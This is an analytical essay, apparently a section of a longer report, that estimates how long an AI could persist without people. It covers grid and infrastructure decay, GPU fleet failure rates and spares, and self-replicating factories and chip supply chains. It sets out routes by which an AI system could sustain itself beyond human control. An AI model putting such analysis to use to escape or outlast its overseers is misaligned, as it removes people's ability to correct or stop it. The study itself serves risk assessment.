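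Water supplies depend on quick repairs to mains. ASCE's *Drinking Water* (2025) reports about 240,000 breaks a year, or 11.1 for every 100 miles of pipe. At that rate, a ten-mile main goes about 11 months between breaks. Customers barely notice most of them because crews fix the pipes. Without crews, the first bad break could cut off everyone downstream, including any power station or data centre that used the water for cooling. The break rate fell by about a fifth between 2018 and 2023, largely because utilities replaced brittle cast-iron and asbestos-cement pipes.

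Bridges last longer. ASCE's *Bridges* (2025) rates 44.1 per cent of the 623,218 US road bridges as good, 49.1 per cent as fair and 6.8 per cent as poor. About 45 per cent have exceeded their planned life of 50 years. The share in poor condition has fallen from 8.7 per cent in 2014, and ARTBA (2025), a road builders' association, puts it at 6.7 per cent in 2025. These figures reflect both decay and repair, so the small share in poor condition doesn't mean that bridges hardly decay.

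Suppose crews take ten years on average to repair or replace a bridge once it becomes poor. For the share of poor bridges to hold steady at 6.8 per cent, about 0.7 per cent of the others must become poor each year. If repairs stopped and bridges kept declining at that rate, 35 per cent would be poor after 50 years. If crews take only five years, the rate of decline must be twice as high, and 55 per cent would be poor. A survey today would find 6.8 per cent in both cases. Both projections are too optimistic because routine work, such as painting steel and clearing drains, would also stop, and bridges that aren't yet poor would decay faster.

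Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed in January 2022, when it was about 50 years old, after inspectors repeatedly recorded problems that nobody repaired. Tolomia estimates, again without citing a study, that most modern bridges would stand for 100 to 300 years without maintenance. Unused bridges would carry no traffic, so the average bridge would probably last longer than Fern Hollow did, but its collapse shows that some would fail much sooner than Tolomia's estimate.

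### Power sources that need little attention

Some power sources could outlast the grid. Hydroelectric plants need no fuel deliveries, and many small ones already run without staff on site, so they could plausibly continue for weeks or months, and possibly longer. Eventually debris would block an intake, a bearing would run short of oil, or a protective relay would stop the turbine until someone reset it. A protective shutdown could come early, because a turbine speeds up when a grid collapse removes its load, and its controls then shut it down. A plant that can't restart by itself would stop on the first day, even with a full reservoir.

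Solar panels have no moving parts and age slowly. In 2012 Dirk Jordan and Sarah Kurtz, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reviewed nearly 2,000 measurements and found a median loss of 0.5 per cent of output a year. At that rate a panel would give 88 per cent of its original power after 25 years and 61 per cent after a century. But the inverters that convert its direct current for the grid usually last only 10 to 15 years. If their average life is 12 years and they fail at a constant rate, only about 12 per cent would still work after 25 years, and fewer if the failure rate rises with age. Most panels would then still generate direct current but have no working inverter to convert it.

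Most grid-connected inverters switch off when the grid fails, so that they don't electrocute people repairing the lines. To keep running, a solar site would need inverters that can run a separate network and batteries for the night, which tend to last 10 to 15 years. Solar power could in principle last for decades, but most existing solar farms would stop with the grid.

Radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, come closest to needing no maintenance. Their output still falls over time, because the plutonium's heat output halves every 88 years. They also produce little power by the standards of a data centre. The three generators on each of NASA's two Voyager probes together produced about 470 watts at launch in 1977, less than half the 1,000 watts that a single modern AI chip can draw.

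### Voyager's help from the ground

The Voyager spacecraft have worked for 49 years since launch and are probably the best evidence that a complex machine can run for decades without anyone replacing a part. Their generators now supply less than half their original power. Plutonium decay alone would have left about two thirds, but the devices that convert the plutonium's heat into electricity have also deteriorated.

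The Voyager probes have had constant help from the ground, however. As their power fell, engineers decided which heaters and instruments to switch off, and after Voyager 1's memory fault they worked out how to move its code. The probes can recover from some other problems automatically. In July 2023 controllers accidentally pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. The probe was due to correct its own orientation in October and would probably have regained contact then, but engineers got a command through in August.

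The Voyagers' 1977 hardware needs human controllers, but an onboard AI might be able to make many of the engineers' decisions, so some future machines may not need them. Distance from Earth has also protected the probes from rain, dust and roots, but they still depend on the supplies they launched with. In Popular Science, the journalist Alan Weisman bets that they will be the longest-lived human artefacts. He may be right that the objects will survive, but within a decade or so they will probably have too little power to run any scientific instrument.

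### Days or years?

People who write about AI disagree over how long electricity would last without maintenance. Some expect it to fail within days or weeks, and any AI that depended on it to stop soon afterwards. Others think it would last quite a while, because solar panels and radioisotope generators need little attention, hydroelectric and nuclear plants might run for weeks or months, and people would no longer be using power. They also argue that a data centre with its own power plant wouldn't need the rest of the grid.

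Much of this disagreement arises because the short estimates are about the whole grid, while the long ones need only one site that still has power. For the whole grid, days seems a better guess than months. Tolomia suggests hours to a few days. Texas and Spain don't prove this, since both grids were in unusual trouble, and a grid in mild weather might run for longer. But somebody has to schedule power stations, supply them with fuel and repair storm damage, and one complete failure is enough to end an unattended grid. Control-room software could delay this by cutting demand early and saving fuel, but it couldn't thaw frozen pipes or remove fallen trees from power lines.

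A single site has fewer parts that can fail, but it is not necessarily more stable. NERC notes that frequency falls more steeply in Texas than on larger grids when a power station fails, because each station supplies a bigger share of the total. The effect is far stronger at a single site with four 250-megawatt generators, where losing one removes a quarter of the supply, compared with 0.4 per cent on a 60,000-megawatt grid. The site would also have to survive the collapse of the surrounding grid, which makes a nuclear plant a poor choice. A hydroelectric plant that can restart by itself, or a solar farm with batteries and suitable inverters, would have a much better chance.

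The number of sites also matters. Suppose 1,000 sites around the world could run separately from the grid, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of lasting a year. Almost all of them would fail, but the chance that at least one survived would be 99.996 per cent. Nearly every data centre could therefore lose power within weeks while electricity was still available somewhere a year later. This calculation leaves out common-cause failures, such as a software fault in a model of inverter that all the sites used. It also doesn't cover how long the chips and servers at a surviving site would work, or whether robots could rebuild anything from there.

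## How long AI hardware would run without replacements

Some sites could keep their electricity after the surrounding grid failed, but their computers would break down one by one. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A typical AI server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, drives and network links. How long a fleet of servers would last depends on how often they fail permanently, but most published records instead count how often work stops.

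### Interruptions and permanent failures

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 unexpected interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware-related faults caused 78 per cent of them. Many of the faults were temporary or kept recurring on the same machines. Operating-system crashes usually cleared when the server rebooted, and Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. Counting every interruption as a destroyed server would therefore overstate the losses, leaving only 43 per cent of the servers after a year.

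The most common cause of the 678 interruptions, at 23 per cent, was the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each GPU. Faults in the GPU's computing circuits caused 7 per cent, and cooling caused two interruptions. Computing faults were the leading cause until Meta's engineers fixed particular problems and removed faulty GPUs more aggressively. The interruption rate therefore depends partly on people removing faulty hardware.

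*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites estimates that a restart fixes 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. Neither figure gives the share of permanent failures, because the remaining failures include some that needed only a reset.

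Operators often remove a suspect machine before finding out what is wrong with it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that automatic removal followed by a restart resolved 73.1 per cent of incidents in one job and 56.8 per cent in another. The system also cleared 24 hangs and slowdowns by deliberately removing more machines than necessary, which spared people a manual search. This makes sense when replacements are available. Without replacements, software would have to retest the machines it had removed, or removals could shrink the fleet faster than wear would.

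Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers newer chips but a much smaller system, with 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in 63 servers. It reports 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers. That is about twice Meta's rate, but 17 failures is a small sample and the two companies counted failures differently. Ten of the failures produced Nvidia error codes, for which the recommended response was to reset the GPU in six cases, reboot the server in two and restart only the job in two. A GPU that keeps failing may still need replacing. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job, though some of these servers were only slow.

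Network links show the same pattern. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection in which an optical link fails permanently once in 10 million hours and drops out briefly once in 300,000 hours, or about 33 brief dropouts for every permanent failure. These figures are planning assumptions, not measurements.

### Training and answering queries

The GPUs in a conventional training run exchange results after every step, so one fault can stop them all. At Meta's rate, a single server would run for about 435 days between interruptions, but a job on 4,000 such servers would stop about every 2.6 hours.

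Larger jobs stop even more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 minutes and take ten minutes to recover each time, so it would spend only 44 per cent of its time training. The rate from the 32,000-GPU job would imply an interval of about 50 minutes, so failures seem to have grown faster than the number of chips. To reduce the lost time, Meta divides the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others continue. This cuts the delay to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80 per cent.

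Separate copies of a model that answer queries are much less fragile. A model with 671 billion parameters needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and a server with eight B200s has 1,536 gigabytes. Each server could therefore run its own copy, and a failure in one would not affect the others.

Companies often spread a copy of a model over dozens of chips for efficiency, but the copy can keep running if one chip fails. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that drops a failed chip and resumes in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart on 80 chips. The models consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. When the failed chip held the only copy of some experts, the system could continue without them, and losing one in 32 experts hardly reduced accuracy. The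 method handles single failures, but not the loss of several servers at once. A shrinking fleet of chips could therefore keep answering queries, with less capacity each year, long after it had become too small to train a large model in a reasonable time.

### Memory errors in newer chips

Newer chips are more reliable than older ones in some ways and less reliable in others. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compared two generations of Nvidia GPU in Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. Memory errors that the hardware couldn't correct were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the newer H100 as on the A100. An H100 had one about every ten years of operation, and an A100 about every 32. Most of the difference comes from the H100s' larger memory, which is 96 gigabytes in Delta, compared with 40 for the A100s. Per gigabyte, errors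 were only about a third more frequent on the H100.

Such an error usually stops the job without destroying the chip. When the GPU next resets, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. The number of spare rows is fixed, so the chip can make only a limited number of these repairs. The replacement failed for eight of 24 errors on the H100s and none of 34 on the A100s, although other safeguards helped the H100s cope with 92 per cent of their errors.

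The H100s were more reliable in other ways. Cui and colleagues found no faults in the links between them, compared with 1,922 in the links between the A100s. But the H100 records cover only 146 days, which is far too short to show how the chips age.

### Two years on the seabed

In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel vessel full of servers to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for 25 months. Nobody could service the servers during that time, and according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, they failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

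That ratio is based on only 14 failures. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers failed underwater (0.7 per cent) and eight of 135 failed on land (5.9 per cent). Microsoft puts the underwater total at 864, which barely changes the result. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 trials, so the difference is probably real, but with so few failures the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from three to 24.

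The project team suspected two main causes. Microsoft had filled the vessel with dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and no technicians were there to knock components while replacing others. DCD also mentions the steady temperature. The data centre on land differed in all three ways, so the comparison can't separate their effects. If the absence of technicians did help, then ordinary maintenance causes some failures.

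Microsoft designed its Natick underwater data center to run without anyone there to repair it. Software took failed servers offline, and Microsoft planned to replace all the servers about every five years. All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers* gives the vessel a planned life of 20 years, which would have included those replacements. The vessel also relied on Orkney's grid for power.

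Natick's 12 racks of servers used FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead*. Modern AI machines use GPUs, which run much hotter. Microsoft has since ended the project, although Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centres, told DCD that "it worked". All About Industries argues that AI racks need continual work by staff, which is impossible underwater. That is a good objection for a company that wants to upgrade its chips, but it matters less if no new chips are coming. Natick makes it plausible that a sealed site could lose under 1 per cent of its servers in two years, but it provides no evidence about years five to 15, when wear could be much worse.

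### Damage from power swings

AI chips can also wear out the equipment that powers and cools them. When hundreds of thousands of GPUs train in lockstep, their power demand rises and falls together within milliseconds. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that these swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early. Operators have had to replace some batteries within months or even weeks, and turbines have cracked at several sites. Someone who works on financing told Malik that some data centres were running only about 80 per cent of the time.

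Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, almost all of whom said the physical strain was evident. This is good evidence that the damage happens, but only weak evidence of how common it is, because the article gives no failure rates, some of the sources are anonymous, and several of those named sell equipment that would reduce the problem.

A site cut off from the grid would be especially vulnerable to swings in power demand, because a few generators would have to absorb them all. Its software could reduce the strain by staggering the work, or by running filler calculations that keep demand steady but waste electricity. Answering queries that arrive at different times also causes smaller swings than training does, which is another reason a fleet that stopped training might last longer.

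### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so none has run for ten years yet. Two hypothetical fleets of 100,000 chips show how much estimates of their lifespan depend on failure rates at ages not yet observed. In the first, 5 per cent of the remaining chips fail permanently each year, regardless of age. In the second, failures follow a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 8 years, so the failure rate among surviving chips rises with the square of their age, and the share still working after x years is e^(−(x/8)³).

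| Age in years | Chips left, constant 5% yearly loss | Chips left, wear-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90,250 | 98,450 |
| 5 | 77,400 | 78,300 |
| 8 | 66,300 | 36,800 |
| 10 | 59,900 | 14,200 |
| 15 | 46,300 | 140 |
| 20 | 35,800 | probably none |

The fleet that wears out does better than the fleet with constant losses for the first five years, then collapses. It would be down to its last chip after about 18 years, compared with more than 220 for the other fleet. An AI that relied on the fleet that wears out would have to be making new chips within about 15 years, while one whose fleet had constant losses would have several decades to start.

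The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but we can roughly compare it with Meta's records. A rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers comes to 0.84 a year per server, or about 0.10 per GPU. If a restart fixes between 23 and 73 per cent of these, roughly 0.03 to 0.08 per GPU remain each year. The rate of permanent loss could be lower, because a reset would clear many of the remaining faults, or higher, because one dead part elsewhere in a server can disable all eight GPUs.

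The table excludes failures of those shared parts. Suppose 5 per cent of servers also failed each year because of a power supply, pump or circuit board, and nobody moved their working chips to other servers. After ten years, the constant-loss fleet would have about 36,000 usable chips instead of 60,000, and the other fleet about 8,500 instead of 14,000.

### Which measurements would decide

To choose between the two curves, we would need to know what share of the surviving chips fails permanently each year. That share would stay at 5 per cent if losses were constant, but if chips wore out it would rise from 0.2 per cent in the first year to 11 per cent in the fifth and 28 per cent in the eighth. Measuring it would require records for each chip, by serial number, of its temperature, its hours of use, and whether it failed permanently or its owner removed it for another reason.

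An average failure rate for the whole fleet could be badly misleading. The fleet whose chips wear out would lose only about 3 per cent of them a year over its first four years. Projecting that rate forward would give 73,000 working chips after ten years, about five times as many as would actually be working.

The best long record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* describes a surge of GPU failures that began in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. Silver sulphide had formed on a type of resistor, a cheap component on the GPU's circuit board, and broken the circuit. The only remedy was to replace the GPU. According to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*, the laboratory decided to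 replace about half of Titan's GPUs.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016 and counted 4,220 failures, either from memory errors or lost connections to the rest of the computer. Both types of failure peaked at around three and a half years, and memory errors had a second peak later. A forecast based on Titan's first three years would have missed most of this pattern.

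Titan shows that many GPUs can fail at about the same age, as in the wear-out fleet. But a defective resistor caused most of the surge, and few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed before the machine closed. H100s have different parts and may have different defects, so we can't apply Titan's curve to them. A fleet of identical chips could last much longer than Titan's, or it could share a defect that doesn't appear until year six.

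### Idle spares and lower temperatures

A fleet could last longer if some of its chips stayed switched off until needed. Boxed spares need someone to fit them, but software could start a server already in its rack. The server would have to be completely off, because Wang and colleagues note that Titan's resistors failed even in idle GPUs as long as current flowed through them.

Suppose the owners of the fleet that wears out run only 50,000 of its 100,000 chips and turn on a spare whenever one fails. If chips don't age while off, the owners could keep 50,000 running for about ten years. If all 100,000 had run from the start, only 14,200 would be left by then. With a constant loss rate, the owners could keep 50,000 running for about 19 years. In both cases, they would start with half the computing power they would have if they ran every chip.

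An AI that used only 1,000 chips at a time could in theory make the same 100,000 chips last about 700 years, since chips in the wear-out fleet run for 7.1 years on average. But switched-off electronics also deteriorate, as moisture corrodes contacts and some capacitors dry out. If 2 per cent of the spares failed in storage each year, the supply would last only about 140 years. The racks, cooling and power supply would have to last as long too.

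Heat speeds up many of the processes that damage chips. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of damage is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to start the process. With a commonly assumed E of 0.7 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 80 to 60 °C slows the damage about fourfold. Other damage depends less on the average temperature. Solder joints, for example, crack from repeated heating and cooling.

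If running cooler only doubled the wear-out scale from eight years to 16, then 78,000 chips would remain after ten years instead of 14,000, and 44,000 would remain after 15 years instead of 140. An operator could achieve some of this cooling by running the chips more slowly, and there would also be less heat to remove as chips failed.

Titan's records support a link between heat and GPU failure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away. In *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, GPUs in the top cage of each cabinet were less likely to survive than those in the bottom one. Cooling air rose through the cabinets, so the top cage was the warmest. But a GPU's position also affected its connections and workload, so these comparisons don't measure how many years a given drop in temperature would add to its life.

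### Accounting life and physical life

Large technology companies generally spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years. They base that period on how long they expect the equipment to be worth using, not on when they expect it to break. A newer chip that does more work for the same electricity can make an old one unprofitable even if the old one still works. Malik reports concern that AI data centres are losing value faster than their owners assumed, which could be due to wear, obsolescence or both.

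Titan was still the world's twelfth-fastest supercomputer when it shut down, though its laboratory had a faster machine by then. In HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), Titan's operations manager said that its components were seven years old and that users were still getting important scientific results from them. If no new chips were available, old ones would be worth running for as long as there was electricity.

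The accounting life isn't a guaranteed minimum either, since half of Titan's GPUs needed replacing within about five years. Early retirement also makes the physical life harder to measure, because a working chip scrapped after five years shows only that it could last at least that long. Buyers of second-hand chips could provide the missing data if they ran the chips until they failed and published the results.

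## What a system needs in order to make all its own parts

An AI could outlast its stock of chips only if it could get new ones made without people. That would take chip-making machines, parts for those machines, materials for the parts, and energy at every stage. The share of these that a system can produce itself, called closure, would have to reach 100 per cent, or come close enough that stored supplies could cover the rest for a very long time.

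### What has to be closed

A NASA team worked on this problem in 1980 while designing a factory that could copy itself on the Moon. Its report, *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, lists three requirements. The factory has to process matter in every way needed to build itself, generate enough energy in the right form, and control all the work. We can test for parts closure by imagining the factory taken apart and asking whether it could make every piece. Sunlight and soil may still come from outside, but nobody has to supply anything finished.

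The factory must also make enough of each part, quickly enough. A workshop that can make every type of bearing it uses will still run out of bearings if it makes one a month and wears out two.

Filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't make its own motors needs a machine for winding wire, and that machine has parts too. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, m further kinds that the factory did not already make, and each of those requires m more. A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part then ends up with

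1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …) = 1,000/(1 − m)

kinds, as long as m is less than one. That comes to 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5, 10,000 if it is 0.9, and 100,000 if it is 0.99. If m is one or more, the list never ends.

The list of machines needed can end, because the world's industry already makes all the machines it uses. The engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more formally that existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite number of operations, and therefore of machines, can make them all. But that finite set could still be as large as the whole economy. Today's industry also relies on people, so it doesn't prove that machines could do the same alone. The NASA team wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and no one has established it since.

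### A machine that builds from a description

Von Neumann, who showed how to get reliable results from unreliable components, also asked what kind of organisation would let a machine reproduce itself. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes his first version of such a machine. It floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts, including switches, girders, sensors, a mechanical hand, and tools for cutting and joining. The machine carries a tape that describes its design.

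*From Idea to Reality*, a history of such machines, divides the design into a constructor, a copier and a controller. Call these three together D, and the description of them on the tape Φ(D). *From Idea to Reality* explains how they use the tape:

1. The constructor reads Φ(D) as instructions and builds a new D from loose parts.
2. The copier duplicates Φ(D) without interpreting it.
3. The controller runs these steps in order, so that the new machine gets its own tape and can start work.

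There are now two machines, each with a tape, and both can repeat the process.

The machine has to use the tape both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. If the constructor had to build the tape from instructions, those instructions would have to describe the tape, including the part that described the tape, and so on without end. Copying avoids this because the copier duplicates the symbols without interpreting them. But a machine that only copied would produce more tapes and no new machines. Cells also use their genes in both ways, reading them to make proteins while separate enzymes copy the DNA whatever it encodes. Von Neumann arrived at the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

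Von Neumann later moved the design from the lake to an endless grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states, which let him specify every step exactly. Pesavento describes a complete machine of this kind in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. Freitas and Zachary (1981) mention Richard Laing's alternative, a machine whose two halves can each examine and rebuild the other, so it needs no stored description.

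Von Neumann's design solves the problem of information, but it leaves out energy and relies on the lake to supply every part ready-made. An AI that copies its weights to another server does only the job of von Neumann's copier, because the weights don't describe how to build the server. To reproduce its hardware, an AI would need a second set of instructions covering mines, factories and chips, as well as machines that could carry out those instructions.

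### Whether machines can close the loop

Biologists have a stricter definition of a system that makes itself. In 1972 Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" for a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and also form its boundary. For example, a cell's enzymes make more enzymes and the membrane that holds them together. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but not car factories.

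The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen put a similar idea into equations, using two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of a loaf is the flour, and its efficient cause is the baker who turns the flour into bread. *A Matter of Time* (2026) explains that a system is closed to efficient causation if other processes within it produce and maintain all its efficient causes. Its materials can still come from outside.

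Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, set out Rosen's model as three equations:

- B = f(A). The metabolism, f, turns food and energy, A, into the cell's products, B.
- f = Φ(B). A repair process, Φ, uses those products to rebuild the metabolism.
- Φ = B(f). The products also rebuild the repair process.

Without the last equation, we would have to ask what rebuilds the repair process, then what rebuilds that, and so on. Rosen ends the regress by making B both a product and a maker. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, point out that this works only under strict mathematical conditions. They prefer a later version by Jannie Hofmeyr, which avoids those conditions by adding stored information and can also represent von Neumann's constructor.

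Rosen went further and claimed that "there can be no closed path of efficient causation in a mechanism". *In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) reconstructs his argument. In a computer, the hardware changes the software's states, but software doesn't make hardware, so every piece of hardware needs other hardware to make it. If we add that maker to the system, the maker's own maker is still missing. Only an infinite system would have no such gap, and Rosen held that a machine must have a finite description.

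The weak step is the claim that enlarging the system always leaves some part it can't make. A workshop can use one lathe to make parts for another, including the same kinds of parts that went into the first. Each lathe needed an earlier lathe, just as each enzyme in a cell came from earlier enzymes. If a cell counts as closed because it makes every kind of part it needs, a set of factories that did the same should count too.

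Wells replies that machines are full of causal loops, and gives Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical theory, as examples. This reply seems inadequate because Rosen's question was about making, and a thermostat and a heater form a loop although neither makes the other. Mossio and colleagues answer Rosen more precisely by rewriting his equations in the lambda calculus, a notation in which the same expression can be a function, its input or its result. Any computer can evaluate such expressions, so a program can simulate Rosen's kind of closure. But Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that no computer we have built makes its own reading head, so simulating closure would not supply a computer with spare parts. They also report that mathematicians still disagreed about whether Rosen's proof was sound.

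In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) make the related argument that computation alone can't produce consciousness, which they think depends on metabolism and self-organisation. Even if they are right, a factory doesn't need to be conscious to make its own bearings, and they leave open the possibility of conscious artificial systems. Rosen's argument doesn't rule out closure for a whole economy of robots and factories, though his critics don't show that machines will ever achieve it.

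### A factory on the Moon and a printer on a desk

The NASA team's factory would start as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would scrape up lunar soil and bring it to a chemical plant to extract the useful elements. Other sections would turn these into parts and assemble the parts into machines. In one design, the seed would produce its own mass in new machinery every year. After ten working years, the factory would be equivalent to 512 seeds, or more than 12,000 if all the existing machines worked together on each new unit.

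That growth requires full closure, which was the team's target. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had concluded that 90 to 96 per cent was achievable, but they considered factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent were "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. If each new 100-ton seed needed even 4 tons of them, people on Earth would have to send 1,024 tons in the tenth working year and twice as much the year after.

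In the team's calculations, the last few per cent of the raw materials were also the hardest to obtain. The factory would have to process nearly 3,000 tons of lunar soil per ton of product to obtain all 84 elements in a mix based on American industry, but only 45 tons for a design restricted to 18 elements. With either design, it could get more than 90 per cent of the required mass from 14 tons of soil or less. An AI that redesigned its machines around common elements could therefore mine much less, though some parts would work less well.

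A factory can use robots to build robots without achieving closure, the ability to make all its own parts. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where industrial robots overseen by about 100 people would make other robots. A plant like that still depends on outside suppliers for metal and chips.

The best-known attempt at a machine that makes some of its own parts is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that prints plastic parts for other printers. According to *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011), people built about 4,500 of these machines in two and a half years. In May 2008, a RepRap at the University of Bath in England printed the printable parts for a second machine. After people assembled the second machine, it printed a working part for a third in about 20 minutes.

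That printer made 48 per cent of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Jones and colleagues put the figure at 13 per cent with these included. A count also gives a plastic bracket the same weight as a microchip. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, thought the share could rise to 67 per cent with a different design, and to 94 per cent if the printer could also use resin, flexible plastic and a metal that conducts electricity. But Sells expected that the printer would not be able to make some of the electronics, the motors, the cable, the solenoids and a heating element until the far future. The project's website, RepRap, later gave a figure of 70 per cent and described plans for the machine to make its own circuitry, though not its chips.

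The NASA and RepRap lists of missing parts both include electronics. Both projects could make the bulky parts first and leave the small, high-precision ones for later.

### How long the missing parts would last

A system short of full closure could keep reproducing as long as it had a stock of the parts it couldn't make. Suppose a robot weighs 100 kilograms and other robots can make all of it except 1 kilogram of chips and bearings. A stock of 10 tonnes would be enough for 10,000 robots. If a population of 1,000 robots lasts five years on average, it needs 200 replacements a year, and the stock lasts 50 years. In general,

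years = (stock × life of a robot) / (missing mass per robot × number of robots).

The table keeps the stock, the population and the five-year lives the same and changes only the share that the robots can make.

| Share of each robot's mass that robots can make | Missing parts per robot | Replacement robots from 10 tonnes | Years for a population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 kg | 1,000 | 5 |
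| 96% | 4 kg | 2,500 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 1 kg | 10,000 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 kg | 100,000 | 500 |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes the stock last ten times as long. If the robots could salvage half of the missing parts in good condition from worn-out robots, the stock would last 100 years instead of 50.

A bigger stock would also help, and 10 tonnes is less than a single lorry can carry. A warehouse with 1,000 tonnes would last the same population 5,000 years if no parts spoiled, but parts deteriorate. If 2 per cent of the stock spoiled each year, the 10 tonnes would last about 35 years instead of 50, and the 1,000 tonnes about 230 years instead of 5,000. Growth uses up parts even faster. A population that doubled every year would use up the 10 tonnes in about three and a half years and then stop growing at 11,000 robots.

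A system with 99 per cent closure could therefore persist for decades, but it could not expand for long. The calculation is far less favourable for the AI's own computers, because the hardest parts of a GPU server to make are the ones that do the computing.

### Organisms need suppliers too

Almost no living thing has full closure, so a system can persist without it. A cell can be simpler if its surroundings supply molecules it would otherwise have to make. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States built a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. It has lost the genes for making most of its amino acids, fats, vitamins and DNA building blocks, so it lives in a rich broth that provides them. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on sugar and a few simple salts, but it has more than 4,000 genes.

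People can't make all their own parts either. An adult has to get nine amino acids, two fatty acids and 13 vitamins mostly from food. One of them, vitamin B12, comes originally from microbes, since no plant or animal can make it. Jones and colleagues argue that nearly every species depends on others in a similar way, and that only a few microbes living on minerals can survive alone. One candidate is a bacterium that made up nearly all the life in water found 2.8 kilometres down in a South African gold mine.

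Jones and colleagues designed RepRap with this in mind. They saw no reason to give a machine on Earth a way of life that had almost disappeared through evolution, so their printer relies on people as clover relies on bees. It makes useful objects, and in return people buy its motors and assemble its copies.

Dependence need not be fatal to a system if its suppliers maintain themselves. Bees and clover do, and the microbes that make vitamin B12 were doing so long before there were people. An AI's suppliers are firms staffed by people, so if people disappeared, those firms would stop operating unless machines had taken over the work.

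### From quartz to chips

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies an AI would need to maintain itself, from self-repair and energy supply to communication between machines. Yamakawa compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT, so it's a useful checklist rather than evidence. Keeping semiconductor factories running is only part of one item, but it could easily be the hardest task on the list.

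The main stages in making an advanced AI chip are these:

| Stage | What happens | Where supply is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Miners extract very pure quartz for the crucibles that hold molten silicon | Much of it comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina |
| Silicon | Furnaces turn quartz into crude silicon, and chemical plants purify it to less than one foreign atom in a billion | A small number of companies |
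| Wafers | Machines pull a single crystal from the melt, then slice and polish it | Five companies make most of them |
| Masks | Electron beams draw each layer of the circuit on a plate | Very few companies make the drawing machines |
| Lithography | Light projects the pattern from the mask onto the wafer | Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines for the finest patterns |
| Building the circuit | Machines etch, coat and treat the wafer, layer after layer, over about three months | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips |
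| Packaging | Machines join the processor to its memory and test it | Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory |

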